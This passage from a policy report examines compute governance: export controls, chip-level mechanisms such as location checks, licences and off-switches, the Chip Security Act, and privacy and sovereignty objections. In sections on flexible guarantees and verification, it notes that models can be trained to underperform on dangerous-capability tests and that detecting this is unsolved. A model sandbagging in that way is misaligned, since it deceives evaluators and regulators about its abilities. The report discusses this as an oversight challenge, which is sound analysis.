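A ban in statute would be much harder to trade away for magnets than a rule that officials can rewrite. The 30-day review may prove weaker than a ban. Congress has a comparable power over arms sales, but the president can veto a resolution to stop a sale, and Congress has never blocked one that way. A ban would also remove some useful flexibility, since it might prevent a future president from offering China chips in return for inspections of its largest data centres.

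### Slowing a rival and making AI safer

The Biden administration justified the controls as a way to slow China's military modernisation and keep a large lead in key technologies. The controls did not require any developer, Chinese or American, to test a model or report a training run. Their record is therefore weak evidence about whether officials could inspect a laboratory or judge a model's dangers, the tasks that most supporters of compute governance care about.

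The controls were in some ways a harder test than domestic oversight would be, because BIS was trying to restrict companies outside its jurisdiction, whose own government opposed the rules, and had to track small chips across several borders. An American regulator watching a data centre in Texas could send an inspector. The test was easier in other ways, because both parties in Congress agree on keeping the best chips from China, and American AI developers lose nothing when a Chinese competitor runs short of chips. Companies far larger than Megaspeed would oppose a rule that slowed OpenAI or Google.

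Proof that export controls delay Chinese developers would not show that the controls make the world safer. A six-month delay would make it safer if American laboratories spent the time testing their models and fixing the problems they found, but it might not if they used the time to build the next model faster for fear of losing their lead.

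## Deciding what to build into the chips

Nvidia grew suspicious of Megaspeed when the firm would not let visiting Nvidia staff inspect its servers. Some engineers and lawmakers would rather get the kind of evidence an inspection provides from the chips themselves. They propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that report on, verify or restrict its use. The mildest would let a chip prove roughly where it is, while the most intrusive would stop it from working unless an authority kept approving it.

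Nearly all of these designs use digital signatures. The signer marks a message with a private key, a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether anyone has altered it. If a chip reports on itself, the private key is inside the chip. Nvidia already fixes keys into each H100 at the factory, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If the chip needs permission from an outside party to run, that party keeps the private key and the chip needs only the public one.

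| Mechanism | What leaves the chip | Who holds the private key | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A signed reply, which a server times | The chip | Prototypes; Nvidia has a related tool in use |
| Signed usage records | Counts of operations, perhaps fingerprints of the model | The chip | Counters exist, but not secure records |
| Expiring licences | A request for renewal | The licensing authority | Some parts exist |
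| Limits on linking chips | Little or nothing after approval | Whoever approves the group of chips | Only designed |
| Embedded off-switches | Random numbers | One authority, or several jointly | Only designed |

### Location verification

A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot have prepared its answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and this signal has to go out and back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres must satisfy

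d ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2

A one-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 150 km of the server.

Real networks give looser bounds. Suppose the chip is 100 km away but the cable takes a 150 km route. Light travels through glass fibre at only about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip through the cable takes 1.5 milliseconds. If network equipment and the chip's signing add another millisecond, the server measures 2.5 milliseconds and can conclude only that the chip is within 375 km. Because all these delays make the chip look farther away than it is, the server can use a fast reply to prove that a chip is near but cannot use a slow one to prove that it is far away.

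A loose bound on a chip's distance from a server is often good enough. Singapore is more than 2,000 km from mainland China, so a reply that reaches a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds shows that the chip is not on the mainland. Hanoi is about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a reply would have to reach a server there in less than 0.87 milliseconds to show the same thing. A second server can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

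Nvidia already collects some location data. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must now use the tool to prove where their GPUs are. This is a supplier's condition, not a law, so Nvidia decides whom it covers. Anti-monopoly writers could fairly object that the requirement also gives the dominant chip designer a better view of its customers' data centres.

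A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. If a Chinese developer rents H200s in Malaysia, the chips will pass every location check because they are where they should be. Location checks can therefore help against smuggling, but catching forbidden rentals also requires customer checks.

### Signed usage records

To oversee training, a regulator needs to know what the chips have been doing. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. If each chip signed its daily total of operations and sent it to a regulator, the regulator could add up the totals to see when a cluster had passed a given threshold. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would pass 10²⁶ operations after 58 days.

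A total of the computing done, like a cloud company's billing records, would not show what the work was for, so the records would need more detail. In one proposal, the chip regularly computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's parameters that does not reveal them. Inspectors could later rerun selected parts of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints. Because they would need access to the model and data, they would do this on a computer cluster that both sides trust.

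Engineers designed the existing counters for debugging, and a regulator could rely on them only if the owner cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists secure metering among the mechanisms that still need research. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

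### Licences and limits on linking

A chip with an expiring licence checks a signed certificate and slows down or stops when the certificate runs out. One version described by RAND Corporation researchers cuts an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a 69-day training run would take almost 19 years. The basic idea has already been used commercially, in Intel processors with features that customers pay to unlock. A renewal request need not reveal anything about the owner's work unless the authority requires that information for renewal.

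A limit on linking chips would leave each one at full speed but stop owners from combining too many. One proposal allows fast connections within an approved group of chips and less than 1 gigabyte a second to any chip outside it. In a simplified case, a cluster training a model with 100 billion parameters exchanges 200 gigabytes at every step. This takes about 0.2 seconds at 900 gigabytes a second, the speed of the H200's links, but 200 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. At the slower speed, 100,000 steps would need 231 days for communication alone.

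No chip has such a limit. Nobody has published an analysis of what communication speed would prevent frontier training without hindering ordinary scientific computing, and training methods that need less communication are improving quickly. Limits on cluster size that rely on equipment outside the chip are closer to being practical.

### Embedded off-switches

An authority cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, especially one with no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving permission.

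The design puts thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential task, such as sending data left or right, and starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner would probably pass to the authority. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then raises its allowance. Every operation uses up one unit, and the block stops doing its task when none are left. If a block handles a billion operations a second, an allowance of 86.4 trillion lasts a day.

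These blocks would take up little space on a chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Running the licensing service looks harder. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that need two licences a day. The authority would then have to issue 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If the service were down for longer than a licence lasts, law-abiding data centres would stop too.

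Petrie leaves open who should give permission. It could be a national regulator, or several countries whose approval the chip requires jointly.

### Flexible guarantees

The other main design puts the controls next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and have access to all the data and instructions that pass between them.

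The system could combine detailed records from many chips into one signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without disclosing the exact number. It could also verify a chip's location or the result of a safety test. The designers want the whole system to be open source so that rival governments could inspect it before trusting it.

The system's settings determine how intrusive it is. An owner might use it only to prove things to customers or regulators. A government or group of governments might instead load rules for the processor to enforce, such as a ban on large training runs without particular safety features. To keep the rules current, the processor could block the chip unless the owner installs an update at set intervals, perhaps every three months. If the enclosure detects interference, it erases the chip's secrets and, optionally, disables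 the chip permanently. The designers keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect the first versions to compromise on security and on how complex their rules can be. Nobody has established how much an AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor. Some of the difficulty has little to do with hardware. The processor could prove that a model scored low on a test of dangerous skills, but developers can train a model to underperform on tests, and detecting this remains unsolved.

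Belfield and Hua's warning about security standards that shut out new companies applies here. An open design that any chip maker could copy would be much less of a barrier than one that Nvidia owned.

### Slowing a chip without stopping it

Licences and off-switches are meant to stop people who should not have the chips from using them. They are less useful if the danger is an AI model that misbehaves on hardware its operator is allowed to use. Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University designed controls for that case in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). They argue that a complete shutdown is too drastic when nobody is sure the model is dangerous, particularly if other programs share the chip.

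Their controls restrict the fast memory that feeds a GPU's processors. They can shrink the shared cache, delay its replies, reduce how much data it delivers, or limit access to the small memories beside each group of processors. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one of these resources to an eighth, or making delays eight times longer, reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. A smaller cache mainly slowed a language model while it read its prompt, and delayed replies mainly slowed it while it wrote its answer. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

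Ma and Forzani see the delay as time to investigate. Their design needs very little extra circuitry, but they have tested it only in simulations of a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. They leave others to decide when to slow a model down. The command could come from a detector on the chip, which would require a better understanding of how models work inside, or from an outside authority that signs it with a private key. The throttling itself doesn't require data to leave the chip.

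### What is ready and what needs new chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness, and some appear at more than one level because they have simple and advanced versions.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Location verification in software, chip registers, simple remote checks on a chip's software |
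| Needs research and development | Secure metering, flexible guarantees, off-switches |
| Speculative | Linking limits inside chips, training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically |

Nothing at the top level needs a new chip feature. A government that wants to oversee training runs in 2027 will have to use customer checks, company records and inspectors. Among the mechanisms that involve the chip directly, location verification is the main one that could also be used by then, because the H100 already has the secure components it would need.

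The mechanisms most useful for checking treaty compliance are among the least ready. If development started now and took as long as the estimate for metering, they would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. New chips might spread faster, since the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again and every new chip had these mechanisms, two-thirds of the total would have them after one year. But the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025, a hundred times the capacity of Colossus in March 2025, would still lack them.

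The paper warns that these controls depend on a concentrated chip industry and may arrive after that concentration has faded. As with export controls, one law could bind any number of American chip designers but not advanced factories in China. The paper also argues that security need not be perfect. For a treaty, it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find, as in nuclear inspections.

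### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have chosen one of the milder options. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification for exported AI chips. The original text (ETO AGORA, *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025) defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, covering software, hardware and physical security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a rewritten version 42–0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). Huizenga said that the bill supported President Trump's AI Action Plan and that the administration had given technical help (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

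The fullest recent text comes from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which he offered for the House defence bill in June. The Commerce Department could choose among four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another body the department trusts, that it can account for all the chips and still controls them
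- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server
- anything else that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and buyers. It could also recommend looser export rules for countries that buy chips with these mechanisms, which would give buyers a reason to accept them.

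| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department would do | If signed in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report on the mechanisms it plans to require | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Propose rules | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue final rules and require mechanisms on exports | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed | December 2028 |
| Up to 2 years more | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses | December 2030 |

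Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's first version gave the department 180 days to require mechanisms, half the time the current version allows. Rehman also wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as many nuclear inspections are, whereas the bill describes them only as "periodic". Both criticisms are reasonable, although the department could still move faster or order surprise visits.

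The June text is weaker than the committee's in at least one way. The March version that Rehman quotes required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, whereas under the June text the rule "may include" that duty. The department could also waive any requirement that placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and showing that other export powers were not enough.

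The Act states that it does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This is weaker than a ban. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that would have prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

The Act would not cover chips inside the United States, which had about three-quarters of the known supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' data, so it would do little to help a regulator monitor training at OpenAI or Google. It would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require the government to spend $12 million up to 2031, about the price of 340 chips at $35,000 each.

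### What Nvidia told Representative Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill and has designed computer chips, says that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Foster told this to MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

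Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone is not enough, but other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says that prototypes already run on H100s and quotes Nvidia as calling location checks in software "technically feasible to develop". The trade associations want someone to validate the technology globally first. The group replies that global validation is impossible if the associations also oppose deployment. A gradual introduction, starting with the countries where smuggling is most common, would address much of the associations' concern, and the June text allows it. The complaint about untested technology also doesn't apply to audits, which the department could require instead.

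By 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act had received the last approval it needed to be added to the annual defence bill, and Faisal reported that negotiators might release the final text within days. That text's options and deadlines may differ from those in Huizenga's June version.

Foster wants a stricter law than the Chip Security Act, which covers only tracking. In 2025 he planned a bill that would both track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He says he will introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip can connect.

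## Weighing the civil-liberties and sovereignty objections to controls in chips

Foster's planned licensing bill would require companies to get permission to run advanced chips they already own. A government could abuse such power at home against critics and companies it dislikes. A country that designs most of the world's AI chips could also use it against buyers abroad.

Digital-rights groups have said surprisingly little about either danger. The Electronic Frontier Foundation fought the best-known earlier attempt to build government access into a chip, in the 1990s, but neither it nor the American Civil Liberties Union seems to have published a position on controls in AI chips. Most objections come from Nvidia, the Chinese government and AI safety researchers. Nvidia and China both benefit from making the controls sound alarming, but their objections may still be valid.

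### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. Officials called this key escrow.

At the start of a call, each Clipper chip sent a block of data that let officials recover the call's key. The receiving chip would not work unless the block contained a correct 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but officials could not recover its key. Few customers wanted Clipper phones anyway, and the government gave up the plan within a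 few years.

In August 2025 Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* used the Clipper chip as its main historical argument against controls in AI chips. Nvidia wrote that researchers had found flaws through which "malicious parties" could tamper with the system. The most famous attack, Blaze's, let users avoid police wiretaps but did not let criminals listen to anyone's calls. It is therefore better evidence that people can evade a badly designed control than that such a control exposes everyone to attack. However, Clipper's stored keys would have been an obvious target for spies.

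AI chips differ from Clipper in ways that mostly favour the new controls. Clipper gave officials the content of private conversations, whereas a location check gives them a machine's approximate location. Clipper was for telephones, while the chips that lawmakers want to track cost tens of thousands of dollars and sit in data centres. The government also kept Clipper's encryption method secret, but the designers of flexible guarantees want outsiders to inspect their design.

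Customers are less able to stop a bad design by refusing to buy it than they were with Clipper, which makes the new controls more worrying in this respect. People who disliked Clipper could use free encryption software instead, but a company that dislikes a control in Nvidia's chips has few other places to buy. Anti-monopoly writers could reasonably count this as another harm of concentration.

### What officials could learn

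A location check reveals which chip responded, when, and how far away it could be. This says less about a person than a phone's location, which can show where its owner sleeps and worships, because chips in a data centre hardly move. A full register would still show how much compute each company or ministry owns, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know.

Whoever runs the servers would hold that register. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends having a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) run them, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would keep Nvidia from learning more about its customers but give hackers a single valuable target. CSET expects location checks to produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and warns that policymakers have paid too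 little attention to the checks' shortcomings.

Records of what chips are doing are more intrusive, partly because errors in them lead to further questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using data such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers were not trying to hide it. Suppose a cloud company has 2,000 large customers, 100 of whom are training models, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both groups. It will correctly flag 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 95 of the other 1,900. Half the flagged customers are therefore not training models, and the obvious way to clear them is to look more closely at their work.

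A control can also leak information it was not meant to report. Petrie calculates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to renew the licences in his off-switch design. He acknowledges that this may worry owners who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet for security. Ten kilobytes is far too little to hold a large model's parameters, but it could hold about 300 encryption keys. An inspector could not tell from the numbers alone whether a dishonest designer had hidden a key among them, because encrypted data looks random.

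### Why stronger verification costs privacy

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension", and that better engineering alone cannot remove the conflict. If a regulator only wants to know whether a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the chips can combine their signed counts and report yes or no. But the result could be the same for a chatbot and for a model that designs toxins. To tell those apart, the regulator has to learn something about the training data or test the finished model.

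A developer can train a model to do badly on tests, so the regulator may also want to check the training itself. Each added check gives the regulator better evidence but requires the developer to reveal more. Petrie and colleagues think their guarantee processor could plausibly verify that a model was not trained to do badly on tests, but say that doing so while preserving privacy would be very difficult.

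Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial answer because they can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below a limit or left out a particular dataset. At present, these proofs take too much computation to be practical for large training runs. They also cover only the claims that someone has thought to check. An inspector who looks through a developer's files may notice a danger that nobody had listed, but can also see trade secrets.

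The word "fundamentally" is therefore too strong for narrow questions but about right for open-ended investigations. A law that requires only a total can combine decent privacy with decent verification, but no method now available allows both when a law requires officials to establish that a model is safe.

### From data centres to personal devices

*Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that some technology policy experts fear even a location requirement could lead to more intrusive controls. Some evidence supports this slippery-slope argument, although such arguments are often weak. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department consider stronger mechanisms after two years, and Foster, one of its sponsors, already wants operating licences as well.

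Controls could also spread to cheaper hardware, because a technical limit can cover consumer products as well as data-centre chips. The American export rule of October 2023 covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold for video games, because it exceeded the rule's performance limit. The usual reply is that lawmakers can limit controls to data-centre chips, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says consumer GPUs could probably be exempt. Lawmakers would need to exempt consumer products by name or by intended use as well as by speed.

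Whether such an exemption lasts depends on what the controls are for. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 50,000 chips to train today, and the number falls tenfold every two years. After eight years it takes five chips, which fit in one computer. To keep controlling that capability, a government would have to regulate ordinary workstations. If it wanted to watch only the most capable models, it could raise its threshold as the frontier moved and keep exempting workstations.

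Aarne and Petrie accept the second, narrower aim. They expect malicious actors to retain access to small amounts of unregistered compute, but argue that the system could still govern the most powerful models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that lowering compute limits to catch small dangerous models would disrupt much legitimate research and business. A promise to exempt personal devices is therefore credible from someone worried about frontier models, but much less so from someone who wants chips to stop every model that could help make a weapon.

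### Switching off critics and competitors

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that governments could misuse hardware controls to watch legitimate research, suppress commercial competitors or deny people compute for political reasons. Location checks would be of little use for this, though they could help officials find a target. Expiring licences and off-switches would be much easier to misuse, because officials could stop a company's work by not renewing its permission.

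Chips that stop working when a licence expires would reverse the usual burden. A government that wants to close a business normally has to issue an order or go to court, and the owner can often stay open while contesting the decision. If a licence expires, the owner has to argue its case after the chips have stopped. Leaving 50,000 chips idle at $2 per chip-hour wastes $2.4 million a day, or $72 million over a month. A large company could survive that, but a research group or a new competitor might give in even if it had a good case.

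In response, the paper proposes giving civil-society groups formal seats in the oversight system, access to its audit logs, and the right to challenge decisions before independent reviewers. These safeguards would help more if the licence stayed valid during a challenge, except in emergencies, because logs alone would reveal an injustice only after the harm was done. Whether these groups and reviewers could restrain a determined government is part of the broader question of how to limit the people who control compute.

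Governments stretch their powers, as the Commerce Department did when it used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. That decision may well have been right, but it is a reason to judge an off-switch by everything officials could do with it, including things its designers never intended.

### Weaknesses that others could exploit

Nvidia compares putting an off-switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It warns that built-in controls create single points of failure, and lists hospital scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its GPUs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the argument to location checks, which it says could compromise the systems that chips power.

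The harm a flaw could do depends on the mechanism. An attacker who broke a well-isolated location check could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, or read the register. That would be a failure of export control but would not stop a hospital's scanner. If the check's software had more access than it needed, though, an attacker could use it to get into the rest of the chip, so a sensible rule would require engineers to isolate the check.

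An off-switch carries a bigger risk, though an attack would work somewhat differently from what Nvidia's comparison suggests. In Petrie's design, a thief who stole the authority's private key could issue licences and keep smuggled chips running, but could not use it to shut down anyone else's chips. To do that, an attacker would have to block the licensing service until existing licences ran out. Thirty-day licences would give engineers a month to restore the service, but would also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for up to a month. A stolen key would also be hard to replace, because the matching public key is built into the chip's circuits.

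Security hardware has a mixed record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, a feature meant to protect data even from a computer's owner. But the H100 already contains factory-set keys and signed software, because cloud customers want their data protected from one another. A location check that uses these parts adds less risk than a new system would. It still adds some risk because it uses existing parts for a new purpose and gives attackers a new reason to study them.

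Supporters of the Chip Security Act also overstate how well it protects against kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the bill merely does not require them. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a ban to the bill.

Publishing the design would let outsiders look for flaws, but Aarne and Petrie point out that experts can miss a subtle one. Some have long suspected the NSA of weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, both of which anyone could read. A factory could also build something different from the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in a thousand for detailed examination. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of picking at least one is

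1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

With only ten altered devices, the chance of detection is about 1 per cent. Sampling can therefore catch large-scale cheating but will usually miss cheating that involves only a few chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model.

### China and the H20

In July 2025, the Trump administration let H20 sales resume. On 31 July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. The official notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security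 had warned that foreign manufacturers might hide backdoors in their products.

Nvidia denied that evening that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access, and published a longer statement days later. In CPO Magazine's view, the longer statement was aimed at American lawmakers at least as much as at Chinese regulators. Nvidia had good reason to address both, because members of Congress wanted to require the chips to be able to report their location, and Beijing wanted assurance that they could not.

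The summons was not itself a penalty, and the fines Geopolitechs mentions, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the company, would have been trivial for Nvidia. A formal security review would have been far more serious. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed one within two months, and some Chinese companies had to remove its products. By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had urged firms to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

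Chinese regulators have not published proof of a backdoor in the H20, so the episode is poor evidence that one exists. It is better evidence that proposing a control can reduce sales, since the Chip Security Act was only a bill. Even that is uncertain, because Beijing had other reasons to discourage the purchases. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and American officials had annoyed people in China by calling the H20 an outdated product that would hold back Huawei.

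CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, also exaggerated the proposal. It cited Clipper as a precedent and said the bill provided for a remote kill switch, which the bill did not require. But a foreign buyer has to consider what an American government might demand later, and the wording of one bill offers little reassurance about that.

### Buyers without a vote

Most countries buy AI chips designed in the United States and have no say in American law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that they will resist remote disablement because it would give a few chip-producing states power over everyone else's infrastructure. The paper contrasts this with nuclear inspection, which depends on the consent of the countries involved and does not let inspectors shut down a reactor from abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Lennart Heim's view that a remote off-switch could deter even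 allies from buying the chips.

Public reactions so far have mostly concerned quotas, tracking and conditions of sale. In January 2025 the European Commission complained that President Biden's diffusion framework restricted sales to some EU members but not others. That November, the Gulf companies G42 and Humain had to accept security and reporting conditions to get permission to buy American chips. Their acceptance shows that buyers will tolerate some oversight when chips are scarce, but it is little evidence of what they would choose if they had another supplier.

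DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify chips' locations. It objected to a government mandate, arguing that this would appear to deepen American control over the technology and make buyers doubt its security and privacy. On this view, a location signal is more acceptable when the customer chooses it. That distinction matters for sales, but a customer who can get chips only by agreeing to the signal has not really chosen it.

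Some Southeast Asian cloud companies are now in that position. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) cites a report that they must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, a rule that one source said would "definitely hurt business". These companies have no vote on the rules set by Nvidia or by Congress.

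The best defense of location checks is that they leave the buyer in control of the machine. There is no comparable defense of off-switches, which matter most to countries that bought and run their own chips to avoid depending on an American cloud company.

### Sharing the keys

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip's licence could require approval from all or a majority of a defined set of governments, so that no single one controls it. Suppose five governments hold keys and a chip needs k of their signatures to renew its licence. The chip stops working if 6 − k governments refuse, because fewer than k are then left to sign.

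| Signatures needed | Governments that can jointly approve a training run | Governments that can jointly stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Unanimity is less safe than it sounds, because any one government could shut off the chips by refusing to sign. Requiring three of the five signatures protects better against a single hostile government, although three allies could still shut out everyone else. Countries outside the five have no vote under any of these rules.

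Law-abiding owners would be better protected from a sudden shutdown if chips kept running until several governments jointly ordered them to stop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that people have proposed this but not designed it in detail. However, this design would also protect smugglers, because the order could not reach a smuggled chip that is offline.

A guaranteed minimum of permitted uses would soften this conflict. Aarne and Petrie discuss a baseline set of rules that would act as a fallback and a "bill of rights", and Petrie and colleagues' proposal includes workloads that nobody could later forbid. A hospital could then keep reading scans during a dispute between governments, while a training run on 50,000 chips would have to pause. This seems the most promising answer to the sovereignty objection, but engineers would have to prevent owners from combining many small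 permitted jobs into one large forbidden one.

Rival countries could also share the work of making the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one from each of two blocs, that locks itself if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly use a backdoor in its own processor. The cost of the security hardware might rise from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. But a hidden fault in either processor could still lock the device, so shared hardware, like unanimous approval, is better at preventing secret misuse than at guaranteeing that the chips keep working.

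### Powers that private companies already have

Cloud companies can already suspend customers without new chips. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and other services, even though India had not adopted the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off.

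The objections about surveillance, due process and foreign control therefore apply to private clouds as well. Customers agree to a contract, but it may let the provider suspend them without a hearing. The fear about personal devices mostly doesn't apply, since a cloud company controls only its own machines. A suspended customer also loses no hardware and can try another provider, whereas an off-switch would still work on a chip moved to another data centre. Someone who objects to off-switches because they threaten liberty should also want rules on when a cloud company may cut off a customer.

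Nvidia's position has moved towards control. In 2025 it rejected comparisons with phone-tracking features because those were optional and "controlled by the user". Its location tool is now compulsory for many foreign cloud companies, and Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, describes the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia has not broken its promise about kill switches, since a location tool is not one. But it can no longer object to compulsory tracking on principle, and a supplier's policy gives customers less protection than a published law with a right of appeal would.

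| Mechanism | Main objections | Replies that help | Similar private power today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Reveals who owns what; could lead to stricter controls | Signals say nothing about the work; an independent body runs the servers; the law bans kill switches | Nvidia's location tool |
| Signed usage records | Surveillance; leaks of trade secrets | Totals instead of details; zero-knowledge proofs for narrow questions, once practical | Cloud billing and network records |
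| Expiring licences and off-switches | Shutdown without due process; foreign control; failure of the licensing service | Appeals before shutdown; majority approval; a guaranteed minimum of use | Suspension of cloud accounts |
| Limits on linking chips | Could hinder science; foreign approval of large clusters | Exemptions for small clusters; little data leaves the chip | Cloud limits on cluster size |
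| Flexible guarantees | Any of the above, depending on the rules; hidden flaws | Open design; processors from rival blocs; a "bill of rights" | No close equivalent |
| Slowing a chip | Could punish disfavoured users quietly | Time limits; notice to the user; a log that outsiders can check | Cloud limits on a customer's use |

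## Choosing between existing chokepoints and a single frontier project

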